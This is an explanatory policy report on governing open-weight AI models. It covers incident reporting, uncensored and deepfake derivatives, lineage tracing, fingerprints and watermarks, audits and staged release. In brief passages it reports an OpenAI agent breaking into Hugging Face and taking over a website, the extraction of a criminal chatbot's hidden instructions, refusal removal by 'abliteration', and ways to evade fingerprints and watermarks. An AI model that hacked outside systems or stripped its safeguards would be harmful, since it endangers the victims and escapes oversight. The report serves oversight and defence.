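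EU regulators have been looking into the breach and similar incidents at Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them. As of 6 December, formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

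### How harms from modified models have come to light

Outsiders have uncovered harms from modified open models by looking where offenders gather. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove such images. Its analysts found AI-generated images on a forum where offenders shared them and discussed their tools. Those discussions helped the analysts link the images to modified open models, which they might not have been able to do from the images alone.

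Casper and colleagues also cite a 2025 investigation by Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks, who examined chatbots offered to criminals under the name WormGPT. He got one to reveal its hidden instructions and technical details, and traced it to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The seller had probably fine-tuned the model. Another chatbot was xAI's Grok, a hosted model, with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

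Neither discovery depended on an incident report from the original developer. SB 53 would not have required one, because the models were far too small to count as frontier models. In both cases the offenders also revealed information themselves, either by discussing their tools or by offering a chatbot that a researcher could question. Someone who neither shares nor discusses a derivative is much harder to find, so the known cases probably make derivatives look easier to identify than they are.

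For the same reason, nobody knows how common such harm is. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how often it happens or how serious it is.

### Are hosted models watched much better?

Developers do not always notice what their own models do. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. If OpenAI could miss this inside its own research network, it could presumably also miss a careful criminal among millions of paying customers.

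A developer can also limit what others learn from its records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the breach at OpenAI's invitation. According to Mission Local, they could examine only an 18-day period and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of a German website, which the company had not disclosed. KQED points out that silence from other developers does not mean they have had no such incidents.

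Hosting therefore does not guarantee that anyone is watching. Its main advantage is that it leaves records someone can search later. After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past test and training runs for similar behaviour. A regulator with the right powers could require a hosted service to do a similar search, but nobody could do one for copies on private machines.

NIST published NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring deployed AI systems, in March 2026. Such monitoring depends on whoever runs the system. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep logs, watch for failures and report them, so open weights need not weaken oversight there, but a criminal who runs a modified version has a strong incentive not to keep logs.

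### Can outsiders report without the developer?

Victims and security companies can report an attack without knowing anything about the model's developer. In California, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs members of the public to the same confidential portal that developers use. New York's law also lets the public report incidents.

These channels are better suited to someone who already knows which model was involved. SB 53 requires the form to include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and nearly every way of qualifying involves a frontier model. A hospital that knows only that some AI agent attacked it would have to guess whether one was involved. California must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. It can share reports with other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public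 records requests. The legislature gets an anonymised annual summary, the first due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later, and other possible victims would need a warning much sooner than either date.

Public incident databases can record a case without waiting for the developer. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which also collects news reports, and the OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. But both depend largely on what journalists and victims could find out, so their records of cases involving an unidentified derivative will usually lack the original model's name.

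Organizations can often defend themselves right after an attack without identifying the model. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its systems and replaced its stolen credentials before anyone knew which model had attacked it, and the hospitals in the invented attack could do the same. The case for outside reporting is strong here, because a prompt public account of how the agent got in would help other hospitals more than a confidential report to a state office.

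Identifying the model matters more for decisions about the next release, because a developer considering a stronger version needs to know whether people have used the last one to do harm. If reports don't identify the original model, one that criminals use often could have the same clean record as one they never use, and its developer could cite that record in good faith. Authorities could reduce this problem by accepting reports that list the model as unknown, keeping any model files that police recover, and updating the report if investigators later identify the original model.

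## How many modified models are there, and can they be traced?

People have shared at least several hundred thousand modified models on public platforms, and nobody knows how many more they keep privately. An investigator who has a modified model's weights can often work out which model it came from. This is harder with only the model's output, and neither the weights nor the output identifies the person who used the model.

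### What researchers have counted

Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). A repository may hold an original model, a derivative or just a compressed copy. More than 60% document no parent model, though some of those hold originals, which have no parent.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count of derivatives in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. Among 2,142,823 public repositories in October 2025, they found 1,033,781 links between a model and one it was derived from. The number of derivatives differs somewhat, because a merger of two models has two links and a derivative whose uploader never mentions the parent may have none. Mergers are common, and Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*,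 put the number on Hugging Face at over 40,000.

Most derivatives are harmless, but some are language models that someone has deliberately altered to stop refusing requests. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs looked for these on Hugging Face by searching 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and going through everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results. It classed 3,471 as original uncensored models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 as compressed copies of such models. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. Uncensored models still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which they complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

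*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on the same platform. The two counts cover different periods and use different methods, so a rough estimate of ten thousand such repositories is safer than either exact figure.

A tool that automates the removal of refusals appeared in late 2025, and uploads of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But 41% of the repositories 10a Labs found hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop and are far less capable than GLM-5.3. These counts are better evidence of how easily people can remove refusals than of how many dangerous models exist.

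Both counts cover only Hugging Face. 10a Labs did not search the Chinese platform ModelScope, private repositories or direct downloads from people's own sites. Neither count includes models that people stripped of their refusals and kept on private machines.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the University of Oxford counted image models made to depict real people. On Civitai, a popular platform for image models, they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Together, these had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. An initial check had suggested that nearly all models with this tag were for photorealistic images of identifiable people. Not all of the people were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

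Hawkins and colleagues then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were intended to depict real people, and 96% of these targeted women. They generated no images for ethical reasons, so the study measures the supply of models, not the number of abusive pictures. It also misses models that people trained at home or shared in private groups, where the researchers expect the worst material to circulate. A person can make such a model from as few as 20 photographs, so there could be many private models.

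### How quickly use restrictions disappear

Many developers attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on using them for surveillance or malware. Xu and colleagues measured how long these conditions stay visible as people make derivatives of derivatives.

Xu and colleagues reconstructed the family tree of models on Hugging Face from the parent models that uploaders declared, the text of model cards, and file names that suggest a compressed copy. A program then scored each model's licence for restrictions on harmful use. On a test set of 200 licences, 96% of those it marked as restrictive were restrictive, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones. Xu and colleagues then started from the 1,916 restricted models that had no parent and traced their 133,812 descendants through up to ten successive modifications, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression.

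The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share with a visible restriction ≈ 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

On this curve, about 59% of direct derivatives still show a restriction, compared with 35% of models two steps away and 20% of those three steps away.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public record contains enough evidence to decide which terms apply to a model. A model fails this test if it has no recognisable licence, if an ancestor's licence is missing, or if it merges parents with conflicting terms that nobody has reconciled. Only 38% of direct derivatives (step one) passed. The share was sometimes above half at steps two to four, but it fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. They define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which no more than 20% of models pass, which here is step seven.

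The record is already inadequate for most derivatives after one step, even though the horizon is seven steps with a 20% cut-off. With a 40% cut-off, the horizon would be one step. Passing the test also does not mean that the restriction survived. A derivative can pass even if its uploader replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one, because the evidence of that change is clear.

Merging weakens restrictions a little further. Uploaders gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merged models that had both restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted. The age of the repositories may explain part of the difference.

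For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main repository of Python software, where packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. An index of licence strictness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps, then roughly levelled off. They conclude that restrictions disappear because of how people derive models, not because of openness itself. This is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the software licences mostly govern copying and sharing, while the model licences in the study restrict harmful use.

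A license restriction may still be legally binding when nobody can find it. Losing track of restrictions therefore matters most to honest users, such as a hospital that wants to follow the original terms but can't find out what they were. Criminals would ignore the terms anyway, and permissively licensed models such as GLM-5.3 had no such restrictions to begin with.

### Tracing a file to its parent

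The simplest way to trace a model is to read what its uploader declared. Hugging Face has a field for the parent model's name, but it is optional and unverified. Xu and colleagues' program recovered about 94% of the parents that an AI judge found in the same records. This figure measures how well the program read the declarations, not whether they were true. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field blank. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that accountability weakens with every re-upload.

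A model's weights are better evidence of its origin. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay numerically close to its parent's. Separately trained models lack this similarity, even if they share a design. To trace a model, an investigator needs its weights and those of its possible parents.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads a sample of the suspect model's weights from fixed positions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about two minutes and requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. The tool then compares the sample with samples from 37 well-known models, using four kinds of measurement. One is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model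 of the same shape. The tool combines the measurements into a probability and declares a match only if it is at least 90%.

In a test with 15 real models and eight possible parents, modelDNA identified all 13 true parents and made no false matches among the other 107 pairs. It can also estimate the proportions in which a merged model combines its parents, and in one case it came within 0.011 of the published figures. However, the test was small, and the publishers of the models had openly documented their parents. Bin Adil and Aamir accept that someone who deliberately disguises the weights might escape detection. Their method also cannot detect distilled models, which learn from another model's answers without inheriting its weights.

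Similarity alone does not show which of two related models came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two people fine-tune the same parent for unrelated purposes. The weight differences between the parent and its two children then have a cosine similarity close to 0 when measured from the parent. Measured from one child, the differences to the parent and to the other child partly coincide, because both undo the first child's fine-tuning. This similarity is about 0.71 if the two fine-tunings changed the weights by equal amounts. The model from which the measured similarity is lower is therefore probably the parent.

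This rule agreed with public declarations on Hugging Face in 95.3% of parent-child comparisons among 176 language models from 16 families. Some of those declarations may be wrong, and the rule works only once investigators know that the models are related.

If a suspect model is available only through a website, investigators can see its answers but not its weights. On the same language models, an existing test that uses only answers found 91% of the related pairs, and more than 99% of the pairs it flagged were related. That is about one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs, which is excellent for checking a particular suspicion but much less useful for searching a whole platform. If 100 of a million models were related to the suspect, the test would find about 91 of them, along with roughly 400 false matches.

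### Marks that developers put in

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret key. The developer can then test a suspect model just by sending it the key. If the model gives that reply, it probably came from the same weights. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such fingerprints can persist through large-scale fine-tuning.

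*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a related method that uses special prompts to reveal a model's preference for some words over others, and tests whether an attacker can hide that preference. Nearly all the suspect models were still detectable when the attacker knew only the general idea, but an attacker who knew the exact prompts and expected words could evade detection completely. The developer therefore has to keep these details secret, so outsiders can't easily trace models themselves.

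Watermarks require even less access, because investigators can look for them in a piece of text, such as a scam email, without using the model. A typical watermark is a slight preference for certain words selected by a secret key. Hosted services can add it as the model writes, but someone running downloaded weights could switch that step off, so the developer of an open-weight model has to train the preference into the weights.

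Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested several such watermarks on a small Llama 2 model. One common type survived compression and pruning (the removal of less important weights), but not merging or fine-tuning:

| What was done to the model | Share of its texts in which the watermark was still detectable |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% |
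| Pruning of half the weights | 98–100% |
| Equal merger with the unmarked original | 50% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on general text | 35% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on general text | 22% |

At this setting, the detector also wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. None of the modifications was meant to remove the watermark, so ordinary users could destroy it by accident.

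Newer methods improve on this, but not enough. Scharff and colleagues trained a watermark to withstand merging, which raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points for one common merging technique. But after fine-tuning, detection on the subject of the new training data still fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%. *MarkTune* (2025) reports strong resistance to changes in the weights. It builds on an earlier watermark whose detection rate fell from 99% to 29% in Gloaguen and colleagues' longest fine-tuning test, so other teams should test the new version before anyone relies on it.

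### Knowing the model does not identify the user

Even a perfect trace identifies only a model. The millions of downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b all have the same weights, so if police proved that a scam email came from this model, they would still know almost nothing about who sent it.

A rare derivative would be a better lead, since its hosting platform may have a record of which account uploaded it. But the uploader may have had nothing to do with the scam, and the scammer may have got the file from someone else. To find the scammer, police would still need other evidence, such as payment records, network logs or a seized computer.

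Tracing can inform a developer's next release and help a platform find renamed copies of a file it has removed. But it can expose people who have done nothing wrong. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which presents another weight-comparison method, notes that revealing undocumented links between models may conflict with developers' reasonable expectations of anonymity. It adds that a similarity score does not establish ownership, and recommends human review before anyone draws conclusions about a model's origin.

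### What hosting platforms can do, and what they do

Platforms can remove files, ban accounts, act on abuse reports, require uploaders to say which model theirs is based on, and make people request access before downloading. These powers matter because most people get models from a few well-known sites.

Platforms have often enforced their rules weakly. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of the 11,598 uncensored models (16.5%), and people can still download flagged models because the flag is just a label on the model's page. At the time of the Oxford study, Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their explicit consent and let users report violations, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models of real people there. Civitai banned suggestive images of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them,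 so an uploader could comply by displaying only innocent samples.

Civitai enforced its rules much better when it looked for violations itself. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material and removing another 5 to 10 models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for photorealistic depictions of minors. This suggests that platforms could enforce their other rules better, but these findings don't cover what people share elsewhere.

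10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each uncensored original, and these remain if the platform deletes the original. But three accounts had made 52% of those copies, and on Civitai one user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models. Banning the busiest accounts would therefore reach far more files than deleting originals one at a time. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs writes that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere, but gives no number. It is too early to tell whether other accounts will take over its work.

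Better lineage records would help honest users, but the rules would have to be strict. Xu and colleagues simulated two rules. Under the first, a model with no licence information inherits its ancestors' terms. Applying this rule to half of such models barely changed the seven-step horizon, because many have no ancestor with known terms. Under the second, every model must have declared terms, and the platform treats a model as restricted if it has nothing to inherit. This raised the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and almost 20 at 75%.

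The second rule looks better partly because the study counts any model with a definite label as traceable, even if the label is only the platform's default. The simulation also does not include uploaders who lie.

A platform could catch some false claims about a model's origin by checking its weights. Casper and colleagues warn that mapping how all the models on a platform are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Checking each upload against a few dozen well-known originals is much easier. If each upload took two minutes, 100 machines could check 2.9 million models in about 40 days, though larger models would take longer. This would usually identify the original model but not the chain of modifications in between, and it would miss originals outside the comparison set.

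### Should people have to identify themselves?

Platforms could also check who downloads a model. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, by the think tank CFG, suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes in high-stakes fields, much as access to some medical databases is restricted. The safety argument is that checks would deter casual wrongdoers, exclude people with no legitimate need, and leave a record to consult if something went wrong. Developers of hosted models can already use such checks.

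The privacy objection is that the same record would show which journalists, activists and researchers had downloaded a sensitive model, and a government or a thief could obtain that record. Checks would also be hardest on some of the people who benefit most from open weights: students, hobbyists and people in countries whose documents a platform does not accept. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closing access may simply move the security problem to places less visible and harder to govern.

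If a model's weights are already public, a check would inconvenience honest users and barely slow a criminal, who could get the model elsewhere. A check could improve safety more for an unreleased model with a few approved users, but only until one of them leaks the file. The record might show who had access, but it could not show who leaked the file if every copy is identical.

Checking uploaders seems easier to justify than checking everyone who downloads. A platform could ask for identification only from accounts that publish large numbers of modified models, which would affect few people and cover much of the supply. Some of these uploaders would probably move to a platform that doesn't ask for identification.

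## Can disclosure to a few replace disclosure to everyone?

Disclosure to a few can replace public disclosure of hazardous details and genuine trade secrets, provided the people who see them are independent and can delay a release. It helps much less with modified models, because regulators and auditors can't monitor copies held by strangers any better than the public can. Most current arrangements are voluntary, incomplete or still only bills.

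### Confidential reports to an authority

Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories give the AI Office a nearly complete report on each model, including their reasons for accepting the remaining risk, but publish at most a summary.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim one. That delay matters little for a hosted model, because the developer can still change it. If the weights are public, thousands of people may have already downloaded a dangerous model by the time the office reads the full report.

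California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This could warn the state about a model before anyone outside the company has it. But the summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, so a company could finish a model in January, publish its weights in February and send the next summary in March. The office also has no power to stop a release.

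Several open-weight developers fall outside these arrangements. Meta declined to sign the EU Code, and the first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no large Chinese developer. These developers must still comply with the AI Act if they put a sufficiently capable model on the EU market, but they have not promised to send this report. California requires its summaries only from large frontier developers. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

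The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, is meant to spread warnings more widely. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said it would improve the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. But in the text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. It does not require anyone to send an alert by a particular date. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, says the Call lacks a means of enforcement.

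The Call does address open weights. Developers acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", which suppresses a model's internal signal for refusal. They also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. The signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive findings and create a public repository, which could include methods for attacking models. Such methods are especially useful to someone who has the weights, so it matters who decides which findings are sensitive.

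The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. Both lists include Mistral and OpenAI, which have published weights, but not Meta, Google, Nvidia or any Chinese developer.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This separate agreement could eventually matter more for incidents involving Chinese models, but President Trump later played down how much cooperation he wanted.

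### What an auditor needs to see

An outside auditor can examine evidence that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, then tell the public what it means. The value of that conclusion depends on what the auditor could see.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its replies. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's records, such as training data, code, methods and internal test results.

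"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. There are far too many possible prompts to try, so an auditor who finds no dangerous behaviour may have missed it. The auditor also can't test the model separately from its filters. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

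An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a bad answer, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the model's refusals hide. Studying the model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from prompts alone. For example, an auditor checking whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users can use prompts only to collect cases in which it doesn't. Finding that the model doesn't internally represent the user's politics would be stronger evidence that it won't. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are still imperfect.

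*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that it carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. This last advantage holds for a hosted model, whose users get roughly the system the auditor tested, but is much weaker for open weights, because downloaders may use a version nobody has audited.

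### Do public weights already meet that need?

Public weights meet about half of the need. Anyone who downloads a model gets white-box access without asking the developer or signing a confidentiality agreement. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model that went much beyond black-box access.

Auditors can't tell from a model's weights alone how the developer made or tested it. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, white-box access lets auditors carry out every kind of attack listed, fine-tune the model and study its internal activity. It doesn't let them assess the developer's methods, inspect the training data, use the source code or design tests that fill gaps in the developer's own.

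An outsider can test a data filter by fine-tuning the model, but an auditor with the filter's records could also find the papers it missed and concentrate the testing on those. Publishing the records would help an attacker do the same, so in this case showing them to a few auditors is clearly better than showing them to everyone or to nobody.

An auditor can also do this while the developer can still withhold the weights. An audit of an open-weight model should therefore come before release and cover the developer's records as well as the model.

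Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit leaks. Auditors could run tests through a remote connection that does not let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Contracts and professional rules could punish auditors who reveal secrets. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person.

An open-weight developer should find some of this easier than a closed one, because it plans to publish the weights anyway. It still has to protect its training data and any versions it has deliberately made dangerous. It also has to prevent an early leak, which would take away its chance to cancel the release.

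### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. It asks each company to have robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

The first deadlines were announced on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments covers how much the auditors may see or whether the public will learn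 what they find.

The controls may not cover the main dangers of open weights. They are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible response to the Hugging Face breach, but it concerns models that a company runs itself. An auditor could approve all of Meta's controls without testing what someone who downloads a Meta model could make it do.

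The accord includes Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, all important American developers of open-weight models. It leaves out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Mistral, IBM and Thinking Machines. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills would go further, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

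The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent organisations for testing.

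Requiring approval before release best fits the problem with open weights, because regulators can't prevent the harm afterward. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, they would match today's best closed models well before then.

The bills would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. An American evaluator can't work inside a company in Beijing without its cooperation. The United States could forbid American companies to host or use an unapproved Chinese model, but it could not stop the developer from publishing the weights elsewhere.

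### Releasing the weights in stages

In a staged release, only a few people get access to the model at first. A developer might start with a filtered hosted service, then let selected partners test the model without filters on its servers. It might later give the weights to approved researchers and finally to everyone. The developer can change its mind until the weights leave its servers.

In 2019, OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, over nine months while looking for misuse. Meta instead offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

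That leak shows why sharing the weights is much riskier than sharing access to the model. If a developer gives the weights to 50 organisations, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Partners who test the model on the developer's servers have no weights to leak, though an intruder could still steal them from the developer.

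Özcan and colleagues would make each step towards openness depend on evidence that the model is safe enough. That makes sense, because testers have little chance to affect the decision if the developer has already fixed the length of the delay. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave partners about two weeks, and Z.ai published no test that the model had to pass.

Staged release is still voluntary, so any developer can skip it. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous. DeepSeek has since added staged release to its policy as an option for some models, but that policy doesn't bind other companies.

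### What supporters of open models fear

Supporters of open models fear that vetting would turn a public resource into a privilege. Whoever chooses the experts also influences which questions they ask, and a company could leave out its critics. Özcan and colleagues cite a report by the software platform GitHub that found a surge of contributors to open AI projects from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Officials drawing up a list of experts in Washington or Brussels would probably miss many of them.

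Excluding independent researchers would harm safety as well as fairness, because they sometimes find things that official testers miss. A developer could reduce this harm by letting an outside body choose the testers and by publishing the reasons for rejecting applicants. Some researchers would still be left out, because the test must stay secret.

Small developers may also be unable to afford an audit. A $500,000 audit is trivial for a company that spends $500 million on training, but it could end a $1 million project. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California largely does, but a small developer can still publish a dangerous model. Requiring cheap screening tests for every model, and a full audit only for those with worrying results, would be fairer than exempting developers based on revenue.

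The public also can't check a conclusion if the evidence is confidential. A developer might say that auditors found its model safe when it had only let them send prompts. Casper and colleagues therefore think auditors should disclose what access they had and which methods they used. General descriptions would reveal little to an attacker and would help readers tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

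Open weights provide a partial check on private auditors, because outsiders can rerun the tests after release. If they found that the auditors had missed something obvious, people would have a good reason to distrust the auditors' next report.

### What safety advocates fear

Many safety advocates accept confidentiality but worry that the auditors will be too close to the companies. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Financial auditing has a similar problem, and Casper and colleagues note that US law sets rules on auditors' independence and requires them to follow common standards. The accord's dated commitments include no comparable rules. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company must follow the accord, reportedly drafted it.

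In September 2026, a group of safety and consumer organisations asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they warned that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". FAR.AI, which tested Inkling for Thinking Machines, signed the letter. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law to require them everywhere.

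Companies also try to influence such laws. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

People inside a company who raise concerns may also need protection. In the Paris Call, as published by Government.nl, policy makers promise secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation, but they set no date for opening them.

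Even an honest auditor may be unable to stop a release. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and Trump called the agreement only "morally binding", according to Rugaber and colleagues. If an auditor warned privately that a downloader could easily make a model dangerous, and the board published the weights anyway, the public would face the danger without having seen the warning. That is arguably worse than having no audit, because the company could still advertise that it had one.

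Government evaluators would not depend on a company's fees, but they could face political pressure. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth and described a race with China that only one country could win. An evaluator working for such a government might hesitate to block a leading American model.

This objection is more serious than the complaints about secrecy, but it has a fairly direct remedy. The auditor or regulator should have to finish its review before the company releases the weights, and should be able to say publicly that it advised against release, without revealing the hazardous details. The public would then know the most important fact, and the company would find it much harder to ignore the advice quietly.

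The table compares how well each arrangement deals with the three conflicts.

| | Hazardous details | Redacted evidence | Incidents with modified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | Helps if the authority reads it before release | The authority can check the evidence, but the public can't | Little help, because the developer often never hears of the incident |
| Outside audit | Helps if the auditor can delay the release | Helps most, if the auditor may say whether the missing evidence matters | Can test likely modifications beforehand, but can't see later ones |
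| Staged release | Gives defenders time, until the weights are public | Little help unless partners also see the developer's records | Leaves usage records only while the model stays on the developer's servers |
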